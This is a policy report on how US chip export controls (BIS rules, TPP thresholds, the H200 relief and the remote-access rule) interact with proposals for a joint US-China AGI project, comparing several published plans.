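# Chip Export Controls and a Joint AGI Project with China: Can They Coexist?

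## What do the chip controls do, and why would a joint project with China collide with them?

Export controls are a government's rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory and who may receive them. Since October 2022, the United States has used these controls to keep the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines used to make such chips, out of China. The Netherlands and Japan, which build some of those machines, also restrict their sale. Some scholars propose that governments, including China's, jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work that people can do. Whether one government could follow both policies depends on how the chips work, how the law works, and what the partners would share.

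### Compute and the companies behind it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, a developer runs text, images and code through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Running the finished model, called inference, takes more arithmetic for every word of output. Compute is the capacity to do this arithmetic. For more than a decade, developers who used more compute in training have mostly got more capable models. Inference also uses a great deal of compute, because today's models work for hours on a single task, often with many copies running at once. A government that limits a rival's chips therefore limits both how large a model the rival can train and how many copies it can run.

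Chips are also easier to stop at a border than ideas. An algorithm can be emailed, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of AI chips or more, and very few companies can produce those chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and AMD, Google and Amazon design others. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all. The high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC depends on a handful of toolmakers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States supply much of the other equipment. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, but SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines.

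### How American export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the chip controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and gives each a classification number; advanced AI chips are 3A090. Whether an export needs a licence from BIS depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the purpose.

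An export that requires a licence can still be approved, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy, which sets officials' starting position on an application. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless there are exceptional reasons to allow the export, while under "case by case" review they weigh each application individually. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore loosen a control without removing anything from its list. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this by moving sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to buyers in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to several conditions.

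The chip rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that the licence requirement also covers exports to any firm whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in one of those places, wherever the firm itself operates. The separate Entity List names particular organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

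Two other kinds of rule extend the reach of the controls. End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with an item. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies Chinese companies with large amounts of compute. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology or tools. TSMC's factories use American machines and software, so an AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan falls under American law even if it never enters the United States.

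Suppose a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre it owns in Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule puts the chips under the EAR, the company's Chinese headquarters triggers the licence requirement, and officials start from a presumption of denial. If the same company wanted them for a site in Shanghai, and the seller shipped them from the United States and met the conditions set in January 2026, officials would judge the application on its merits. BIS added the rules in layers, and they are not always consistent with one another.

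To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation (how many binary digits the chip uses for each number). The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The H200 performs half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so the score is the same. A manufacturer therefore cannot lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in another format. Restrictions on data-centre chips start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance for their area. The January 2026 relief has a ceiling of 21,000. The H200 is well below that ceiling, and AMD's MI325X is just below it at about 20,900. Nvidia's later B200 scores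 above 35,000 and remains subject to the presumption of denial.

BIS also measures whole data centres in TPP. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the remote-access rule's threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, counted across data centres that work as one. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H200s. A frontier training run needs many times that number.

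### From October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools bound for China, and restricts the help Americans may give Chinese factories in making advanced chips.
- July and September 2023: Japan, then the Netherlands, begin to require licences for exports of advanced chipmaking tools.
- 17 October 2023: Answering public comments on its first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) simplifies the performance thresholds, adds destinations and covers Chinese companies' operations abroad.
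- 2 December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and two more foreign direct product rules. A law firm's summary, Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, gives their aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.
- 15 January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), with licensing for AI chips worldwide and a new control on the weights of some advanced models.
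- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 30 September 2025: BIS extends its restrictions on listed organisations to the companies they own. It suspends this "Affiliates Rule" in November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the pause to 10 January 2027.
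- 15 January 2026: H200-class chips for buyers in China move to case-by-case review.
- 12 June 2026: The AI company Anthropic takes its two newest models offline after a government directive against their use by foreign nationals, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
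- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect. It also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, among them Malaysia and Singapore, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The controls have mostly tightened over these four years, though Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the expansion as coming "in fits and starts". The two largest relaxations, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and the H200 decision, both came in the last fourteen months.

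### What the controls are for

The official reason for the controls has been military from the start. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that advanced chips help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and that China wants to use AI models built on such chips to surpass the United States and its allies militarily. The 2026 remote-access rule also cites weapons, along with cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. American officials also cite military-civil fusion, the Chinese state policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies, as a reason to distrust assurances that a buyer is civilian.

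Besides their military purpose, the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China in AI generally. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the ban on the best chips this way, and Squire Patton Boggs' summary of the December 2024 rules suggests the same aim. However, the goal of American leadership can also be used to justify loosening the controls. BIS gave it as the reason for relaxing the H200 policy in January 2026, on conditions meant to ensure that exports to China would not leave American customers short of chips.

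Inspectors in a shared data centre might satisfy Washington if it objects only to Chinese weapons laboratories using the chips, but they would not if it objects to China having frontier AI at all. BIS does sometimes treat uses differently, as in the remote-access rule, which exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because BIS considers them less of a threat. But AGI is a poor candidate for such an exemption. A system that can do essentially all economically useful work can presumably also help design weapons and break into networks, so it would make sense to cover AGI even if the controls had a purely military purpose.

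### What a joint project would pool

In a joint AGI project, two or more governments fund and oversee the development of frontier AI together. The partners would pool compute, staff, know-how, money and the finished models. The United States restricts China's access to all five, some much more firmly than others.

The strictest rules apply to compute. A Chinese partner cannot expect a licence for the best chips, either at home or for its own data centres abroad. Renting computing power used to be the way around this, because BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing it over a network was not an export (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Since November 2026, a data centre abroad that serves Chinese companies above the threshold has needed a licence. BIS reviews those applications case by case, a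 softer standard than the presumption of denial for the best chips.

The rule on deemed exports would apply to the project's staff. If an engineer from China learned controlled technology at a project site in Texas, US law would treat that as an export to China. Published research is exempt, so ordinary academic collaboration remains possible. Americans who went to work in China would face the limits on helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic went further than both of these rules, because it concerned foreign nationals who were only using a finished product.

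The control list covers the technology for designing and manufacturing advanced chips as well as the chips themselves, but it has no separate entry for methods of training models. Companies protect those methods mainly as trade secrets, and American and Chinese researchers who trained a model together would reveal many of those secrets in the ordinary course of work.

The US Treasury restricts investment separately. Since January 2025 it has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop the most compute-intensive AI models, and it requires them to report some other investments. Governments could fund a joint project directly, but any plan that relied on private American investment in a Chinese partner would need an exception.

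The written law covers finished models least. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but the remote-access rule removed that entry before BIS had enforced it. This is a large gap, because a partner that receives the weights can run the model on its own chips for as long as it likes. Anthropic's models were under restriction for two and a half weeks, which suggests that Washington would close the gap quickly if a transfer to China looked likely.

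### Three answers

One answer is that the two policies are incompatible, because the controls are meant to keep China from frontier AI, or at least from the means of building it, while the project would build it with China. A share of the project large enough to interest Beijing would give China what the controls withhold, and a token share would give Beijing little reason to join or to end its own programme. This argument is strong if China would join mainly to own the technology. It is weaker if Beijing mainly fears losing a race, because joining could then be worthwhile even without the chips, as a way to see what the Americans are doing.

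On an opposing view, the controls make a bargain possible. China wants chips it cannot buy, so the United States can offer access to them in stages. Washington has shown that it can loosen the rules, and diplomacy already affects them. ABC News reported that on 16 November 2026 President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary may have delayed restrictions on a Singapore-based chip buyer to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. But the conditions on the H200 relief concern American supply, product testing and customer screening, and none requires the Chinese government to do anything on AI safety. The leverage has also settled little so far. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open when Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day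 the remote-access rule took effect.

The remaining way to reconcile the two policies is to let China share the compute without ever holding the chips. The project's hardware would stay in data centres outside China, and Chinese participants would send their work to it over a network or travel to the site. The American side could cut off this access, whereas it cannot recall a chip already in Shanghai. The remote-access rule now restricts this route. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), to stop Chinese companies getting round the chip controls through data centres in other countries. Officials can still license such access case by case for a project their own government supports. But training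 produces a file of model weights, and keeping the chips out of China would do little for the purpose of the controls if participants took home the weights or the skill to make them again.

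## Who has proposed building AGI with China, and what do they say about chips?

Scholars and research groups have proposed plans for building AGI with China, but only a few are detailed. Some planners would keep the chip controls and use them against anyone who stays outside the project. The two who argue most explicitly for a joint laboratory never mention the controls, although they want China to have half the compute.

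### One laboratory and an equal share

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the United States and China jointly set up and run the world's best AI laboratory. Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston.

They start from the danger of a race. A country that came second might face a rival with unassailable military dominance, and a country that saw itself falling behind would have a reason to attack before the leader finished. They do not think arms control can help much, because a government that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicines, inventions and wealth that would come from it, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. They conclude that both countries would do better to get the technology at the same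 time.

They think this is possible because a model is a file. Whichever country is ahead could copy its best model to the other without losing the use of it, and the other would catch up at once. If both countries always have the best model, neither gains a decisive advantage by building it first, so there is no race to win. A promise to share would not be enough, because either government could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. The joint laboratory is meant to solve that problem. As long as it makes the best models in the world, each government knows that the models it receives from the laboratory are the best that exist.

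The laboratory would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one. Goldstein and Salib's example is a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek called "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it, so that it could quickly gather the largest stock of compute anywhere. Its researchers would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions, each fitted to that country's politics and values. The two countries would split inference compute roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib say little about governance. They give no voting rule or host country, and they do not ask anyone else to stop training frontier models.

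Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips, and two countries can't use the same chip at the same time. If the United States had ten chips for every Chinese one and both held the same AGI model, the United States could run ten copies for each Chinese copy. Because AGI can do a researcher's work, the United States would also have ten times as many AI researchers working on the next model, and the race would start again from the shared model. Goldstein and Salib recognize this problem, writing that the best model is of little use to a country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival. Their remedy is the equal split. In the ten-to-one example, each side would get the use of 5.5 of every 11 chips, so the United States would give up the use of 45 per cent of its chips.

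Goldstein and Salib do not say which chips they would divide. If they mean only the laboratory's chips, then Google, Amazon and other American companies outside it could still run far more copies of an AGI than anyone in China. If they mean all the chips in both countries, the transfer would be enormous.

The export controls exist to prevent that transfer, and they had been in force for two and a half years when Goldstein and Salib published in April 2025. Perhaps the two assume, reasonably, that governments ready to merge OpenAI with DeepSeek would also rewrite their trade rules. But then the project would replace the controls instead of coexisting with them. The project and the controls could coexist if the laboratory's chips stayed outside China, but Washington might then be able to switch off China's half at any time, and Beijing would probably not consider that an equal share.

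The controls also bring back the problem of trust. A partner that holds the base model can keep training it at home, and the partner with more chips can take it further. While the controls last, that partner is likely to be the United States. China would therefore have good reason to suspect that the Americans were hiding a better version, which is the suspicion the joint laboratory was supposed to remove.

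The laboratory's value also depends on whether there is a race to end. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study Chinese AI policy, argue in *The Wire China* that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. Its top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says the decision to let some H200s go to China suggests that Washington has not consistently raced either. If China is not racing, a promise of parity in AGI may not tempt Beijing much, and compute for ordinary industrial use may tempt it more.

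### Chips as a benefit of membership

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle the arrival of AGI, presents the plan as work in progress and says many of its details are surely wrong. The proposed body, "Intelsat for AGI", is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

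The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence, plus countries that the chip supply chain depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other governments and very large companies could buy in later. The draft treaty invites China by name. Forethought does not include China among the founders only because it presumes the United States would refuse.

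Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding members, reasoning that this makes China more likely to join. Taiwan could still apply later, under the name Chinese Taipei. This is a large concession for Chinese participation, since the project would begin without a formal commitment from Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders together 15 per cent, and later members could buy 23 per cent in stages. The last 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. Even if China bought all the shares on sale, it would have about 24 per cent of the votes.

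Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model's weights, need two-thirds of the votes. The founders have 67 per cent, just enough to pass them without China. If a single founder of average size broke away, the others would need votes from outside. China would then have real influence, though still far less than under an equal split. Forethought's main text, but not the draft treaty, also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, which stops the United States and China from settling a major question between themselves.

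Forethought would keep export controls, but under the draft treaty they would depend on how the buyer's country stands with the project. Today they depend on whether the buyer or its parent company is based in China. Member countries could buy frontier chips, which Forethought describes as "H100s or better". The H100 is an Nvidia chip that calculates as fast as the H200 but has less memory.

A country that stayed outside the project could be in good standing if it had not attacked members, by cyber attack or otherwise, and could show that it had not trained a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100s about four months at half their top speed. Countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.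 They would get no right to buy chips. All other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

China could thus get chips by joining the project and accepting the limit on training, and the controls would give it a reason to join as long as it could not get the chips another way. The founders would control access, because the draft treaty makes it a major decision whether to turn an applicant away and whether a country is in good standing.

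Offering China chips in return for membership has weak points. The January 2026 relief also covers the H100, so Chinese buyers can already apply for the chip that Forethought gives as its example. Membership would be worth much more to them if it brought Nvidia's B200 and later chips. Forethought also suggests that the suppliers might sell the most advanced chips only to the project, in which case China would get votes and profits but not the best hardware. The offer also works only if the supplier countries all withhold chips from China unless it joins. Forethought lists a threat by those same countries to supply China instead among the threats that might push the United States into an international project. If they carried it out, China could have the chips without joining.

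China would host none of the project's hardware. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Only the founders would hold the kill switches and the pieces of the divided model weights, safeguards meant mainly to prevent an American takeover.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rejects even this limited role for China. It calls a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable" and prefers one led by the United States with its allies and Western AI companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The countries in the project would keep and strengthen the export controls, partly as leverage for other purposes later. Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies, but it considers the risk of racing or conflict with an excluded China a drawback.

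### A monopoly or a halt

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Every signatory would outlaw training runs above a set size on its own territory, whereas in the two plans above, governments hope to stay ahead of other developers or persuade them to stop. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations, a thousand times lower than Forethought's. The United States and China could champion the plan together, and all other countries could join.

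Member countries would receive the consortium's results, beginning with scientific breakthroughs from narrow AI systems and later the economic gains from general ones, but membership would not give them access to the research itself. The consortium's scientists would pass strict background checks, work in separate compartments and promise not to do similar work after they left. The consortium would vet its findings before sharing them with outside researchers, even those from signatory countries. Hausenloy and his co-authors leave the voting rules and the politics of the ban for others to work out.

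They are more definite about chips. Members would impose export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment, against countries that had not signed and signatories that broke the rules. China would not face these controls if it signed and complied. They do not explain what would happen to the existing American controls on China. They write in a footnote that only "a handful of entities" could not buy AI chips, although by October 2023 the licence requirement covered all of China.

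Choosing a site has also become harder. Hausenloy and his co-authors wanted neutral ground and gave Singapore as an example because it is on good terms with both powers. Since November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, so the consortium could not equip a site there without American permission.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also want a legal limit, but they would let nobody exceed it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive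 Council, which would act only by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of its technical body. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs above 10²² would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site open to inspection.

The agreement's chip rules use the language of BIS but reverse its policy. Sales of AI chips between parties would have a "presumption of approval", so an American company could normally sell its best chips to a Chinese one. Countries outside the agreement would face a "presumption of denial". The Executive Council would have to approve any transfer of machines for making AI chips, after weighing the risk that the buyer's country would divert them or leave the agreement.

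Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly because AI chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a chip factory can keep producing for much longer. A country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. The consensus rule would also bind the United States. It covers transfers within a party's territory, so China could block new machines for a factory in Arizona.

China would get far more hardware under Scher and colleagues' agreement than under Forethought's, because it would face much tighter limits on using it. Inspectors would watch every large cluster and nobody could train a frontier model, so it would matter less who owned the chips. A joint AGI project could not offer China more chips in exchange for a ban on frontier training, because its purpose would be to train frontier models. It could use inspectors to check what the chips were for, but without a general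 ban, a hidden cluster would be more useful.

Scher and colleagues leave room for joint development later, since one of their possible conditions for ending the halt is a cautious "globally-monitored AI development project." They ask Taiwan to accept inspections without becoming a party to the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear sites through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They admit that their plan gives up the American lead in AI, that inspectors might learn secrets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

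The limit has become harder to enforce, both in this agreement and in the consortium. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Scher and colleagues, which is above the limit. Anyone can download that model, so neither a monopoly nor a halt could now keep the whole world below the limit. At best, a new agreement could prevent the next, larger models.

### What Chinese officials and scholars ask for

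Chinese leaders object to technology restrictions in general terms and rarely mention chips when they propose cooperation. Parwaz Radio's *China's Premier takes aim at AI 'Monopoly' as US effort quickens* reports that in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang acknowledged that a shortage of semiconductors was a major bottleneck. Li warned that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would turn AI into a game for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), through which countries could share insights and talent.

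A year later, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, announced the organisation's founding in Shanghai and called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. That is presumably aimed at the American controls, but Xi did not mention chips or AGI. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, regional centres for AI applications, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. By then China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Xi's offers would spread the use of AI but would not pool the compute or staff needed to build a frontier model.

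Chinese academics have been more specific about working with the United States. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian proposes expert talks on frontier risks, better channels for reporting serious incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. Sun Chenghao adds shared methods for classifying risks, and pilot projects in climate monitoring, disease forecasting and education. Xiao complains that Washington increasingly treats export controls and investment limits as matters of national security. Neither makes cooperation depend on chips or suggests that the two countries build a frontier model together.

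Another contributor, Lu Chuanying, points out that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. In his account, China focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services, while the United States focuses on building more capable models. Joining an AGI project would therefore mean adopting a goal that Beijing has not publicly set for itself.

Chinese scholars put chips first when they write about bargaining between the two governments. An analysis of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, published by Fudan University, opens with advanced chips and export controls. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the American trade representative said afterwards that the summit had not touched on the controls. Beijing probably wants the chips, but it has not publicly offered any specific AI cooperation in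 return for specific relief from the controls.

MIRI compiled *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list of encouraging Chinese statements that it updated in October, to show that China is willing to cooperate. The list includes calls for global rules, human control of nuclear weapons, an international institution to govern AI and ways to stop dangerous systems. It includes no offer of joint development, although such an offer would be an obvious entry.

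### No government has proposed a joint project

No government, including China's, has publicly proposed that the US and China develop AGI together. The closest to an official suggestion is *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, that urges the two countries to work together on AI "development and governance". An agreement to hold talks prompted the commentary, and the two governments have since agreed on little else.

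In September 2026 the US and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

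American business leaders have asked for somewhat more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a deal between Trump and Xi to avoid losing control of AI, and said it could fit on one page (ChinaTechNews, *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, 2026). Elon Musk suggested that leading companies in the two countries evaluate each other's models before release (Ruberry, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, 2026). None of this would require governments to let more chips into China.

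The table sets out what each group of proposals would mean for the chips.

| Proposal | Members and control | What they would do together | What happens to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib, 2025 | United States and China; no voting rule | Build one frontier model in two national versions | A roughly equal split of inference compute; no mention of export controls |
| Forethought, 2026 | US-led founders with 67% of votes; China may buy in | Build AGI, with all data centres in founding countries | Members may buy frontier chips; countries not in good standing lose all AI trade |
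| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Open to all states, perhaps led by the United States and China | Build advanced AI in one secure institution and ban it elsewhere | Controls on chips, designs and tools against non-signatories and rule-breakers |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | United States and China, each with a veto | Halt frontier training and verify the halt | Chip sales between parties normally approved; tools only by consensus; outsiders normally refused |
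| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025 | United States, allies and Western companies; no China | Build frontier AI among allies | Existing controls kept and strengthened |
| Chinese officials and scholars, 2025–26 | WAICO, the United Nations and talks with Washington | Share applications, training and safety work | General objection to technology restrictions; no specific demand tied to cooperation |

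## Which export rules would have to be relaxed?

Proposals for a joint project differ most in where they would put the chips, and the location largely determines which export rules the United States would have to relax. Sending chips to China would require the most relaxation, hosting them elsewhere would require less, and giving China only a finished model would require none under today's rules. No version of the project requires the United States to release chipmaking tools.

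### The controls, layer by layer

The control list covers AI chips under entry 3A090 and the servers and other computers that contain them under entry 4A090. Networking gear and other products containing a restricted chip carry the suffix ".z" and also need a licence. Two parts of the EAR impose the licence requirement. Section 742.6 applies to chips going to particular countries, and Section 744.23 applies to particular uses and buyers, including companies headquartered in China that want chips for sites elsewhere.

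The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the licensing requirement for Chinese-owned buyers out of section 744.23, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. When BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, an exporter could therefore have concluded that the requirement had lapsed. BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the requirement dates from November 2023 and has stayed fully in force. Officials still presume that they will deny license applications for these chips, except under the H200-class relief of January 2026.

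High-bandwidth memory has a separate entry, 3A090.c, which BIS added in December 2024. It covers memory sold on its own, which Huawei and other Chinese designers need for their chips, and officials also presume they will deny export licenses for it. The entry does not cover memory that the manufacturer has packaged with a processor, as in the H200, so a project that bought complete chips would need no relief from this control.

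The controls on chipmaking tools cover machines that print, etch, deposit and inspect the layers of a chip. Section 744.23 also requires a licence to send almost any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, to a factory in China that makes advanced chips, or to send parts to a Chinese company that builds chipmaking machines. "Advanced" here means logic chips made with processes of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and comparable memory. Officials presume they will deny licences for Chinese-owned factories, but they treat foreign-owned factories in China more leniently. Samsung and SK Hynix have annual licences for tools, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

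A Chinese company can also design a chip and pay a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) to manufacture it. BIS controls this route mainly by regulating the foundry. In October 2023 it put 13 Chinese organisations involved in AI chip design on the Entity List, so foundries now need a licence to send them chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). Since January 2025 foundries have also had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for example with an approved packaging company's count of the chip's transistors. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to rebut that presumption, and Morrison Foerster notes that the options now depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. Under these rules, TSMC could hardly make a chip for the project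 if the Chinese partner had designed it.

Section 744.6 requires American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if no American product changes hands. An American engineer would need one to improve SMIC's yields for a month, but not to spend the month training a model in Shanghai, unless the work served the Chinese military or a weapons programme. Officials judge these applications much as they judge applications for tools.

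The remaining entries cover software and technology for designing or producing the restricted chips and machines. The December 2024 rule clarified that they also cover some software keys, which unlock design programs. These entries would matter if Chinese and American engineers designed the project's chips together.

### The January 2026 rule in detail

The relief that the Bureau of Industry and Security granted in January 2026 is the nearest thing to a precedent for supplying a joint project in China. Besides the TPP ceiling of 21,000, it limits a chip's memory bandwidth to less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth matters because a chip running a large model often spends more time fetching the weights than multiplying them. Nvidia's H200 (4,800 gigabytes per second) and AMD's MI325X (6,000) both qualify, while Nvidia's B200 (8,000) exceeds both limits.

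Only chips sent from the United States are eligible. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and shipments directly from there to China still face a presumption of denial. On the day the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers. The law firm Baker McKenzie connects the two measures with Trump's December 2025 announcement that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

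The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that production for China will not take factory capacity, anywhere in the world, from similar or better chips meant for American users. The total sent to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the seller has already shipped for use in the United States, measured in TPP and counted separately for each chip model. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, its Chinese buyers together could receive at most 500,000, or a third of the combined total.

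This cap would rule out the equal split of compute that Goldstein and Salib want, even if officials approved every application. China's allowance would also stop growing once American buyers moved on to newer chips. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have no allowance, because the cap is half of the chip's American sales.

Before each shipment, a laboratory in the United States must test a sample and confirm that the chips perform as the seller described. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no stake in the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters who use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

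The seller must also confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons purposes and that no barred organisation will use them, in person or over a network. The customer must describe its physical security and how it screens its clients, and the seller must list any planned remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

If the customer rents out computing power, its clients need BIS's permission to share model weights trained on the chips with anyone the application did not name. If a joint project rented a data centre in China, this condition would give BIS some control over who received the project's model, even though no entry on the control list covers model weights.

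The relief survived the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule's changes does not mention the January policy, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote on 4 December that the United States still allows H200s into China case by case. Nvidia has stopped selling them under licence, so a joint project that wanted H200s for China would have a legal route but would first have to persuade Nvidia to resume sales.

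### Three designs against the layers

The table compares three ways to organise the project. "Outside China" includes the United States.

| Control | Chips shipped to China | Compute hosted outside China | China receives only the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips and servers | Must relax: licences for H200-class chips, and approval against the presumption of denial for newer ones | Must relax for large sites in other countries; no change needed for sites in the United States | No change needed |
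| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | No change needed | No change needed | No change needed |
| Chipmaking tools and parts | No change needed | No change needed | No change needed |
| Chip design and foundry services | May have to relax, if China's share includes Chinese-designed chips made in Taiwan | No change needed | No change needed |
| Help from Americans | No change needed | No change needed | No change needed |
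| Chip software and technology | May have to relax, for controlled software supplied with the servers | May have to relax, if Chinese engineers help design the hardware | No change needed |

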